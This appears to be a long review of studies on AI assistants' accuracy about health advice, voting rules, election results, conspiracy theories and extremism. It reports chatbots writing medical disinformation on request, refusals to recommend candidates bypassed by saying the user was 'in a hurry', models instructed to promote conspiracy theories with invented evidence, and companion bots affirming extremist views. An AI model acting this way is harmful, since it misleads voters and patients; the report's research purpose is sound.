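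Advice about masks would have been harder for an assistant to get right. In February 2020 the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying them, partly to save supplies for health workers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began recommending cloth face coverings on April 3. On June 5, the World Health Organization (WHO) began advising the general public to wear masks in areas where the virus was spreading. An assistant that deferred to either agency in March would have given advice that both later withdrew. In May, an assistant that followed the CDC would have disagreed with one that followed the WHO.

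The US Food and Drug Administration authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with Covid-19 in March 2020 and revoked the authorisation in June. An assistant that relied on an article from April could have told a patient in July that the authorisation was still in force.

Deferring to an authority usually makes an assistant more accurate, but it also makes assistants more likely to all be wrong at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that a health authority is right about a new disease 90% of the time, while assistants that weigh the evidence themselves are right 80% of the time. If three such assistants err independently, all three are wrong in 0.8% of cases. If all three defer to the authority, each is wrong half as often as before, but all three are wrong together in 10% of cases. Real assistants' errors are far from independent, so deferring increases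 shared errors by less than this example suggests. Most people would still be better off with the authority's advice, as long as the assistant tells them how certain that advice is.

Authorities can also contradict each other for years. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended a COVID-19 vaccine for all children aged 6 to 23 months, after the federal government stopped routinely recommending it for healthy children. An American parent who asked for "the official advice" that autumn needed to know about both positions.

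A good reply about masks in May 2020 would have given the CDC's advice and its date, mentioned that the WHO did not yet agree, and explained that people without symptoms could spread the virus. That would have been more useful than either agency's advice alone, and it would have prepared the user for another change. It would also have answered a user who asked "they lied about masks, didn't they?" without endorsing the suspicion or denying that the advice had changed.

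But an assistant that lists what each institution recommends can make a settled question look open. The CDC's website had stated that vaccines do not cause autism. On November 19, 2025, the CDC revised the page to describe that statement as not based on evidence. Large studies had found no link, and medical organisations objected to the change. An assistant therefore has to consider the evidence behind a recommendation as well as which institution made it.

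About a week later, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, tested whether six chatbots would write false health claims on request. Their six topics included the claims that vaccines cause autism and that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. They judged the replies by the scientific consensus, so a chatbot that deferred to the CDC's new page could have failed. They sent each chatbot 30 direct requests, 30 that used a character and 30 that used a fictional setting. The table gives the number of replies, out of 30, that presented a false claim as fact.

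| Chatbot | Direct request | Character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Grok | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta AI | 14 | 28 | 24 |

Every request asked for the falsehood, so these figures do not measure how often a worried person would get a false answer to an ordinary question. They are more relevant to how easily someone could respond to an outbreak by filling the web with convincing false articles that other assistants might then find in a search.

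ChatGPT and Copilot both used OpenAI models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5, respectively), but ChatGPT wrote no disinformation, while Copilot wrote it in 60 of 90 cases. The model versions differed slightly, but the gap suggests that the safeguards around a model matter a great deal and that two products with the same supplier won't necessarily fail together. Safeguards can also get worse, as Copilot had refused every direct request in a similar test in 2023.

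The claims in this test were old, and the right answers were well known. In the first weeks of a new disease, neither the reviewers nor the chatbots would have had a consensus to rely on.

### Out-of-date voting rules

Election rules are easier to check because legislatures, courts and election offices make them and usually publish them. But they differ between states and change often, so they are a good test of whether assistants keep up with official changes.

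In July 2024, Grok produced the false claim that it was too late to put a new presidential candidate on the ballot in nine states. Tisler and Clapman, of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, pointed out that the question wasn't hard, because Joe Biden had not yet become the Democratic nominee. Grok repeated the error for 10 days, according to election officials quoted by Fernando (2024) in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*. X then placed a link to Vote.gov, a federal site, before Grok's answers about elections.

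Earlier that year, the AI Democracy Projects had asked more than 40 election officials and AI experts to judge five models' answers to 26 questions from voters. Most raters considered 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024). Four of the five models wrongly stated that Nevada voters had to register weeks before the election, although the state had introduced same-day registration in 2019. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers had used an interface for software developers rather than its consumer chatbot.

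Assistants have improved since then. The nonprofit States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews common voter questions. Its report *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in autumn 2025, but none in January and February 2026. The later round covered only three states, down from six, so the choice of states could explain part of the improvement. Many answers were also incomplete. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

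A larger test in June 2026 still found many errors. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish. They work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. They deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. For each state, fifteen questions were ordinary ones about voting and five contained a false or misleading claim.

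In English, 71% of the answers to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

Nearly all the models shared some errors. Arizona gives voters a few days after the election to confirm a signature that officials cannot match. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days, although the deadline for 2026 was five calendar days. With Election Day on Tuesday, November 3, the real deadline was Sunday, November 8, but a voter who relied on the old rule would have thought it was November 10. That voter could lose their vote even after checking the answer with four other assistants.

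All six models said, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania officials could reject a ballot just because the date on its outer envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ruled against this in 2025. Models also often gave Minnesota's old rule about who could witness an absentee ballot, which the state had changed in 2024. These mistakes are less dangerous than the Arizona one, since a voter who takes unnecessary care with a date or a witness can still vote. But someone who had already posted an undated ballot might wrongly think it would not be counted.

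Differences between models help show where an error comes from. In Arizona, the best and worst models' accuracy differed by only 23 percentage points, and no model exceeded 70%. de la Fuente and colleagues think that up-to-date information was hard for any model to find. In North Carolina, accuracy ranged from 27% to 87%, so the information was evidently available and some models handled it much better than others. A clearer official page might therefore fix the problem for every assistant in Arizona, while a voter in North Carolina could get more accurate answers by switching assistants.

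Arizona and Minnesota had changed their rules in 2024, yet models were still giving the old ones in June 2026. Such a long delay is a bad sign for a pandemic. In April 2020, an assistant would have had to detect that the CDC had reversed its advice on masks that week, while months of older articles remained online.

How a voter words a question can also affect whether the answer includes the current rule. Utah asks voters to write four identification digits on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials could still accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about the digits, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, as a voter who had never heard of the digits would, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check.

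Spanish speakers got worse information. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, mostly because more of them left out details such as deadlines. Answers that cited no sources were especially poor, probably because the model had not searched the web. Only a third of these answers were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were.

### The tests before the 2026 midterms

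The tests closest to the November 2026 midterms suggest that the choice of assistant still mattered. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to put real voters' questions to seven AI products. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises McQue's report for NPR, gives these figures. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, reports that IFPG's error rate was 5.1% across all voter questions, not just logistics.

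Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards might have been inactive because IFPG did part of the research through the developer interface. IFPG said it had compared the two versions of Claude and found their answers similar. Microsoft told NPR it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

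IFPG concluded that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. That is reassuring about correlated failure, because a voter who got a wrong answer from one chatbot had a good chance of getting a right one from another. But the number of people who get wrong answers from a chatbot also depends on how many use it. By Pew's figures, ChatGPT has more than twice as many American users as Copilot and about seven times as many as Claude. If users of all three asked about voting equally often, ChatGPT would give wrong answers to about as many people as Copilot and to twice as many as Claude, even though it had the lowest error rate of the three.

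*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the *Washington Post* asked six popular chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at an address in every US county. The chatbots did not name the congressional district in 48% of more than 3,000 guides. When they did name one, they got it wrong 22% of the time, so about 11% of all the guides placed the voter in the wrong district. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) calls the 48% figure an error rate, but a guide that names no district is incomplete and not necessarily wrong.

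ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Claude reported that two Wyoming politicians were competing for a Senate seat, when one was running for state treasurer and the other for superintendent of schools.

The *Post* traced some of the errors to voter-guide websites, many of which appeared to be AI-generated. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on a small site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it, and he corrected the page. Although nobody had intended to mislead voters, everyone in the county who asked ChatGPT the same question could have got the same wrong answer.

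Amazon identified the cause of Alexa's errors and paused the assistant's ability to make voter guides. OpenAI also appeared to change how ChatGPT responded after the newspaper contacted it. Outside audits have led to repairs before. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that its research substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German.

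Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news, and found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government. A fully accurate answer could therefore fail because Forum AI considered one of its sources poor. Grok had the highest rate of factual errors, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

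| Test | Period | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects, in Proof News | January 2024 | Answers most raters judged inaccurate | 51% |
| States United, first round | Autumn 2025 | Answers with a factual error | 6.9% to 8.2% |
| States United, second round | Early 2026 | Answers with a factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | By May 2026 | Election answers with a factual error | Nearly 36% |
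| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate answers on voting, in English | 12% |
| IFPG, in Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate answers on voting logistics | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | By October 2026 | Guides that named the wrong congressional district | About 11% |

The three most recent rates for voting procedure range from 11% to 14%, but the tests differ too much to average meaningfully. For ordinary voters, IFPG's 5.9% is probably the most useful figure in the group, because it counts answers that could cause someone to lose their vote.

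The share of voters exposed to these errors may be small. According to Wilkins, Pew found in October 2026 that 8% of US voters had used a chatbot to look up election information. The *Post* cites another survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to do so, a figure that may be higher partly because "AI" can include the summaries above search results. Even 8% of US voters is more than ten million people.

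### Sending voters to an official site

An assistant can avoid many of these errors by sending voters to the office that makes the rules. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in 88.2% of its answers about where to vote, but in only 33.6% of its other answers. Polling places depend on a voter's exact address, so ChatGPT could do little but refer people to the official lookup tool, while a question about a registration deadline seems answerable without a referral.

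Around February 2, 2026, during the study, Google's AI Overviews began replacing written answers about elections with lists of links. States United counted this as a complete loss of referrals to state sites, because there was no longer any text recommending them. That seems too harsh, since a list may contain the right site and cannot misstate a deadline, but the user has to recognise the official site among nearly ten links.

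Referring people to official sources works only if they consult them. The chatbots in the *Post*'s test usually included a warning or a link to an official tool, but often put it below hundreds of words of partly wrong information. Jevin West, who co-founded the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told the *Post* that disclaimers have limited effect because many people will not check.

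The official site also has to be current. Citing more government pages evidently does not guarantee better answers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models in the June test, although government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. de la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to remove old PDFs and pages from past elections because an assistant can easily treat them as current rules.

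OpenAI and Anthropic now get voting information from the same nonprofit, Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists registration, deadlines and voting locations among the information OpenAI brings into ChatGPT. The arrangement should have reduced errors about procedure by November, but it would not necessarily have fixed the *Post*'s voter guides, which required lists of candidates. It also means that a mistake by Democracy Works could appear in both companies' assistants. That risk is probably worth taking, because a specialist that monitors rule changes should make fewer mistakes than a general web search, and a single correction would fix both products.

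### Advice on whom to vote for

Recommending a candidate is a different problem because auditors have no correct answer to check the recommendation against. The companies generally train their assistants to decline, but voters have found ways around this. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026) describes a Los Angeles Democrat who photographed her ballot and asked Claude how to vote. Claude declined at first, but when she asked for progressive groups' views and strategic options, it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass.

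Before the midterms, NPR tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates to three invented New York voters: a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five initially refused, but NPR got past most of the refusals by adding that the user was "in a hurry". Within two or three prompts, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI gave both the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates who matched their stated views. Gemini refused every time, and no chatbot gave the independent a list.

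OpenAI objected that NPR had tried to elicit a particular response and that few voters use ChatGPT in this way. Anthropic said Claude's two lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts. In about 0.01% of a sample of its US conversations from late September, users asked whom or what to vote for. That share would probably be higher in the last days before an election, and research on candidates may influence voters who never ask for a recommendation.

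If assistants mostly match candidates to what each voter already wants, their advice will not push everyone in the same direction. A slight bias shared by all the assistants would be more serious. Suppose 8% of voters consult assistants, and the advice leads one in twenty of those voters to switch from one candidate to the other. That moves 0.4% of the vote and changes the margin by 0.8 percentage points, enough to decide a close race. Nobody has shown that assistants did this in 2026.

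Assistants could share a bias because of their sources rather than their models. Yamil Velez, a Columbia political scientist, told the *New York Times* that assistants probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, since their views are easier to find. Campaigns have begun publishing material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use. IFPG found that chatbots used less trustworthy sources when researchers repeated opponents' criticisms of candidates. But de la Fuente and colleagues found no tendency to cite partisan sites in answers to ordinary questions about voting.

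Models' descriptions of candidates can also change quickly with the news. During the 2024 campaign, researchers including Chara Podimata of MIT sent about 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less strongly with almost every adjective except "incompetent", according to Briefly. The researchers caution that other events could have caused the change. The change would be consistent with many models shifting how they describe a politician at about the same time.

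The study also showed that answers depend on how users steer the conversation. Cen, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that a chatbot could start with a fairly generic answer instead of tailoring it immediately. People would then get more similar answers, which helps if the generic answer is balanced but would spread any error in it to more people. Podimata, Adam Berinsky and Charles Stewart III are studying how answers vary between users. Their work is at an early stage, but Berinsky told Hsu that voters should be wary of treating AI as neutral.

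States United also tried to test whether browsing history affects Google's answers, using an account that had browsed election-sceptical material. All 79 of the account's results came after Google had switched from written answers to lists of links, so the test could not show whether the account would have received different written answers.

### Who won?

All of these tests took place before the polls closed on November 3, 2026, so they do not show how assistants handled the counts or any disputes over them. People are most likely to ask the same question at the same time on election night, when the official figures change by the minute.

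An accurate partial count can show the eventual loser ahead. Suppose that 60% of voters go to a polling station and choose candidate A by 60 to 40, while the other 40% vote by post and choose candidate B by 70 to 30. If officials count the polling-station votes first, A leads by 20 percentage points. When they finish, B has won by 52 to 48. Similarly, in Pennsylvania in 2020, Donald Trump led on election night, and Joe Biden overtook him as officials counted postal votes. State law had prevented them from starting on those ballots before Election Day.

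If an assistant predicted the winner of an election from an early lead that later changed hands, it would give everyone the same wrong answer. The losing candidate's supporters might then suspect fraud, and an agreeable assistant could agree with them. To prevent this, the assistant needs to give the latest totals and explain which ballots officials have counted and which remain.

OpenAI arranged for the Associated Press, a news agency that has long counted American votes, to supply ChatGPT with live totals in the United States and Brazil. This should prevent the assistant from relying on an old article or a rumour about the count. OpenAI notes that election officials remain the authority on certified results. When the AP declares a winner, that is a projection by journalists, and officials may take weeks to certify the result.

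Before the election, all the platforms IFPG tested commonly cited prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi when asked who was winning a race. A market price can be a reasonable forecast, but it reflects traders' bets rather than votes. On election night, a rumour could move the price, and an assistant that cited the new price as evidence would make the rumour look better supported.

Assistants handle familiar claims of fraud well. In the June test, the six models refuted 91% of the false or misleading claims about elections in English and 89% in Spanish. They affirmed 4 of 300 in English and 7 in Spanish. This fits the AI Democracy Projects' 2024 results, in which the only question every model answered accurately was about evidence that the 2020 election had been stolen.

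A new dispute would be harder, because the models did best on specific claims about past elections, which journalists had already investigated at length. They did worse on vaguer concerns, and five of the six failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues regard their results as a best case, because they asked each question once, with no argument from the user. A language model scored the answers, though analysts checked a 5% sample and agreed with its scores at least 92% of the time.

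Warning voters about false claims before they encounter them, known as "prebunking", may help. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave registered voters AI-written prebunking material, either as an article or in a conversation with a chatbot, shortly before the 2024 election. It reduced their belief in election rumours, and the effect was still measurable in the week after polling day. An assistant could do the same on the afternoon of an election by explaining to anyone who asks about the count why an early lead may disappear.

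An official election result can be false. After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, the electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner but did not publish results from individual polling stations. The opposition published tally sheets from most of the voting machines, which showed that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won by a large margin. An assistant that followed the election authority would have told everyone who asked that Maduro had won, but one that rejected official results whenever the losing side objected would have been wrong about the United States in 2020, when courts and recounts upheld Biden's victory.

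An assistant can distinguish these cases by checking what evidence each side has published and whether outsiders can verify it. In Venezuela, the opposition had the tally sheets and the council had released nothing comparable. In the United States, officials published local results, and Trump's campaign had the chance to challenge them in court. On the first night of a new dispute, much of this evidence may not exist yet. The assistant would then be most accurate if it said that officials have announced a result and the other side disputes it, and named the records that would settle the matter.

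## Do assistants draw people into conspiracy belief and extremism, or out of it?

People often settle on an explanation for a shocking event before there is evidence to support one. Within a week of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, half of Americans had heard that it was staged, and 11% believed it; 38% had heard that Democratic operatives planned it, and 12% believed that. Talking to an assistant could strengthen or weaken such a suspicion, and experiments show that language models can push people either way.

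### Arguing against a new conspiracy theory

In 2024, researchers reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%. Many of those theories were decades old, so the model could draw on years of investigation and debunking. Much less of that material exists for a week-old theory. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method still works on theories that new.

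They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after the Trump shooting and another 6 to 8 days after a gunman killed Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants described what they thought had happened, and a language model summarised each person's view in a statement. Participants then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The main analysis covers the people whose views a model classed as conspiratorial or possibly so, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second.

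The researchers assigned about half the participants to a conversation with one of Google's Gemini models, which they had instructed to argue against the theory using evidence. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event. The rest debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. The debunking conversations lasted about seven minutes on average.

Debunking lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's death, compared with the debate about pets. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the fact sheet did, so the fact sheet itself apparently lowered belief by only about one point. The researchers found no reliable difference between the parties. But participants had averaged about 64 on the conspiracy questions beforehand, so a typical participant still leaned towards the theory afterwards.

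The Gemini model changed its approach when it had few facts. Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so the model used less factual argument than it did against older theories. It more often stressed how much was unknown, recommended credible sources or asked what evidence would change the person's mind. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in those conversations the model argued much as it did against older theories. The experiments did not compare these approaches, so they don't show that stressing the unknowns persuaded people.

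In the Kirk experiment, the researchers also asked about support for political violence. Support averaged 10 to 12 points out of 100 in every group, and debunking made no difference. With scores that low, the experiment could hardly have detected a reduction.

The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police arrested another gunman, who had been hiding on Trump's property. Among 270 of the original believers who answered questions about this second case, those who had talked to the debunking model had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, 872 believers answered questions about an attack on a church in Michigan, and the earlier debunking had made no significant difference to their views of it. Those who had talked to the debunking model scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs,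 such as the idea that hidden groups control world events, but this difference was no longer significant after adjusting for who had returned for the follow-up. The Kirk follow-up was larger and its analysis was preregistered, so its weaker result probably deserves more weight.

Two details suggest what could go wrong outside an experiment. In the Trump study, 32 people quit during the debunking conversation and three quit during the debate about pets, though the debunking group was only about twice the size. People who can close the app whenever they like would presumably quit more often, and many would never start. In 34 conversations in the Kirk study, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered, as other assistants did in public. Seven of those people were in the main analysis.

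Instructing an assistant to debunk a theory also assumes that the theory is false. If the assistant gave everyone the same arguments against a suspicion that later proved correct, that would be a correlated failure too.

### Arguing for one

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), a partly overlapping team, tested the opposite instruction in four further studies, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had each person talk to a model told to argue either for the theory or against it.

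The first study used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed the safeguards. On a 100-point scale, it raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The second study used the ordinary GPT-4o and found similar changes of 11.9 and 12.9 points. The ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to, so its safeguards did little to stop it. On average, debunking changed belief about as much as promotion did, but it produced large changes more often. In the first study, debunking shifted 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion.

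These shifts are larger than the seven points in the crisis experiments, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Participants in the promotion studies were undecided, whereas most in the crisis experiments already leaned towards a theory. The promotion studies also measured change from before to after the conversation, without a control group that talked about something else.

In the first two studies, people thought the model that misled them had made better arguments and given them more new information. In the first, trust in AI also rose slightly more after people were misled than after debunking. A company that relied on users' ratings could therefore miss this fault, as OpenAI missed that GPT-4o was overly agreeable.

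Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, as the third study did, made a large difference. Promotion raised belief by just 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. GPT-4o did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the others, it could still persuade people with true but selective facts, much like the bot in the spiraling model that could not invent evidence.

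In the fourth study, researchers allowed newer models to invent evidence and left their built-in safeguards in place. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to promote a theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it tried | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
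| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so people believed it less afterward. Claude raised belief the most, though its proportion of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini. This is more evidence that a model can mislead people without constantly making false claims. A developer can evidently build a model that resists this kind of instruction, but three of the four companies had not.

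False beliefs that a model had produced were easy to reverse. After the first study, people had a second conversation in which they learned that the model had deceived them and saw its false claims rebutted. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the study. But this correction came within minutes and addressed exactly what each person had heard. Someone who gets a false answer on the night of an attack and closes the app will not normally receive such a correction.

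People were also more cautious about what they would post than about what they believed. In the fourth study, participants drafted a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, that share rose by about nine points, which could have been chance. Nobody published anything, but if people behave this way in a crisis, many of the false beliefs an assistant creates will stay private, which would make an information cascade less likely.

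### What assistants do without instructions

All these experiments gave the model a side to argue for, which an ordinary assistant doesn't have. They therefore measure how persuasive a model can be, not how it responds when someone asks about a rumour.

A company could make its assistant promote one side, deliberately or by accident. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. This is the closest real case to the promotion experiments, since one instruction affected conversations across X.

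The best evidence on assistants' normal behaviour is an audit from November 2024. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) put scripted questions to seven chatbots (counting two versions of ChatGPT and two modes of Grok), posing as someone "casually curious" who had heard a theory and wanted to know more. Five of the theories were old, such as the claim that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks. The other four, about recent news, were that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, that Trump had staged the July shooting, and that Trump or his advisers had rigged the 2024 election.

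Most answers described the conspiracy theory and countered it with facts. The chatbots gave a factual rebuttal to leading questions, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", 78% of the time, and to neutral ones 73% of the time, so they were no more compliant when a question assumed the theory was true. Chatbots did far better on these questions than on Suzgun and colleagues' false-premise questions, probably because the web is full of rebuttals of famous theories.

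A theory's age did not reliably predict how well the chatbots handled it. They firmly rejected the claim about Hurricane Milton, which was about a month old, but countered the claims about the staged shooting and the rigged election less consistently. They did worst on the assassination of John F. Kennedy, where they presented conspiracy theories alongside the official account and encouraged users to look into them. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies build safeguards around particular subjects, especially racism and national traumas such as September 11. If so, a new theory would be poorly covered until somebody noticed it. The researchers recommend training chatbots to recognise conspiratorial lines of questioning on any subject.

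The products also differed. Perplexity gave facts and sources most consistently. Gemini declined to answer 36 questions, mostly political, and suggested a Google search. Grok's "Fun Mode", which xAI removed from its menus the next month, joked about whether Trump had rigged the election and never said whether he had. When asked about September 11, Grok recommended websites that promote the conspiracy theory, with a note that experts disputed them.

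The audit used single questions, tested models that are now two years old, and did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind. Even its newest theories had been circulating for days or months, so it only partly shows how assistants would respond on the first night of a crisis. A later test used longer conversations, but it was about extremism rather than rumours.

### Extremism is more than a false belief

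*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) defines radicalisation as a process in which people adopt an extremist ideology or conspiracy theory and increasingly identify with it. Some also come to support violence. A person can wrongly believe that a shooting was staged and never want to hurt anybody. Correcting false claims would not change the mind of someone who has the facts right and still thinks the victim deserved to be shot. Most people with radical views never act on them.

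Few documented cases suggest that a chatbot radicalised somebody. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged about 5,000 messages with a chatbot on Replika, an AI companion app, and regarded it as his partner. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) described this as still the only confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped someone radicalise themselves towards political violence, though a case in the French courts suggested something similar. Chail also had mental health problems, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed.

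In most of the later cases, attackers used chatbots for planning. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* reports a broader count by Tech Against Terrorism of more than 30 public cases linked to over 70 deaths. These figures don't show that chatbots changed anyone's views. More than a billion people use AI, so some attackers would be among them even if AI had no influence on extremism.

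The strongest recent allegations concern Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. Lawsuits against OpenAI claim that ChatGPT built a detailed profile of the attacker over months and responded to her grievances with empathy, as a friend might. OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but did not alert the police, and she opened another. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, argues that such conversations can shape a person's grievances even when no extremist is involved. Varga, who developed a product that monitors conversations for signs of this, acknowledges that the recent cases do not prove a single causal pathway and that most of the evidence consists of case studies written after an attack.

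### Testing chatbots on extremist conversations

Dukić and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested ten chatbots on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Their analysts played a curious user, one who already held extremist views, and one who wanted to act on them. They held 180 conversations of ten prompts each, without trying to get around the chatbots' safeguards. They scored each of the 1,800 answers from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk), counting 4 and 5 as high risk.

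| Chatbot | Type | Average risk | High-risk answers out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama (Meta AI) | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | General | 1.3 | 2 |
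| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social network popular with the far right, usually added extremist ideas that the user had not asked for. One in 30 answers from the nine mainstream chatbots was high risk, and most of these came from the three companion chatbots. High-risk answers more often confirmed a conspiracy theory than called for violence. More than half of the mainstream chatbots' answers clearly challenged the user or set a boundary.

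Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the safest chatbot in this test, where none was told to promote anything. It was also the only one that consistently calmed conversations down and recognised where they were heading. In the promotion experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, a different model from the same company, was the most persuasive of the four models told to promote a conspiracy theory. A model's ability to mislead people when instructed therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how it will respond to an ordinary user.

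The mainstream chatbots' answers were about as risky for dangerous users as for curious ones, with an average risk of 1.8 for the curious user, 1.6 for the committed extremist and 1.7 for the user who wanted to act. Risk rose during conversations, from an average of 1.6 in the first answer to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi changed the most, sometimes rejecting an extremist claim at the start and repeating it by the end. Some of this rise may come from the method, because the analysts pressed harder wherever they saw a weak answer. A determined user might do the same, but someone who asks two or three questions after an attack would mostly see the safer early answers.

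Gemini's result matters more for large-scale harm than Arya's or Nomi's because far more people use Gemini. It gave 14 of the 21 high-risk answers from mainstream general-purpose chatbots, and it accepted the user's framing without challenge in 23.9% of its answers. That rate does not estimate what its ordinary users see, since hardly any of them talk like the extremists in the test. A chatbot's behaviour can also change suddenly, as Grok's did after its July 2025 update.

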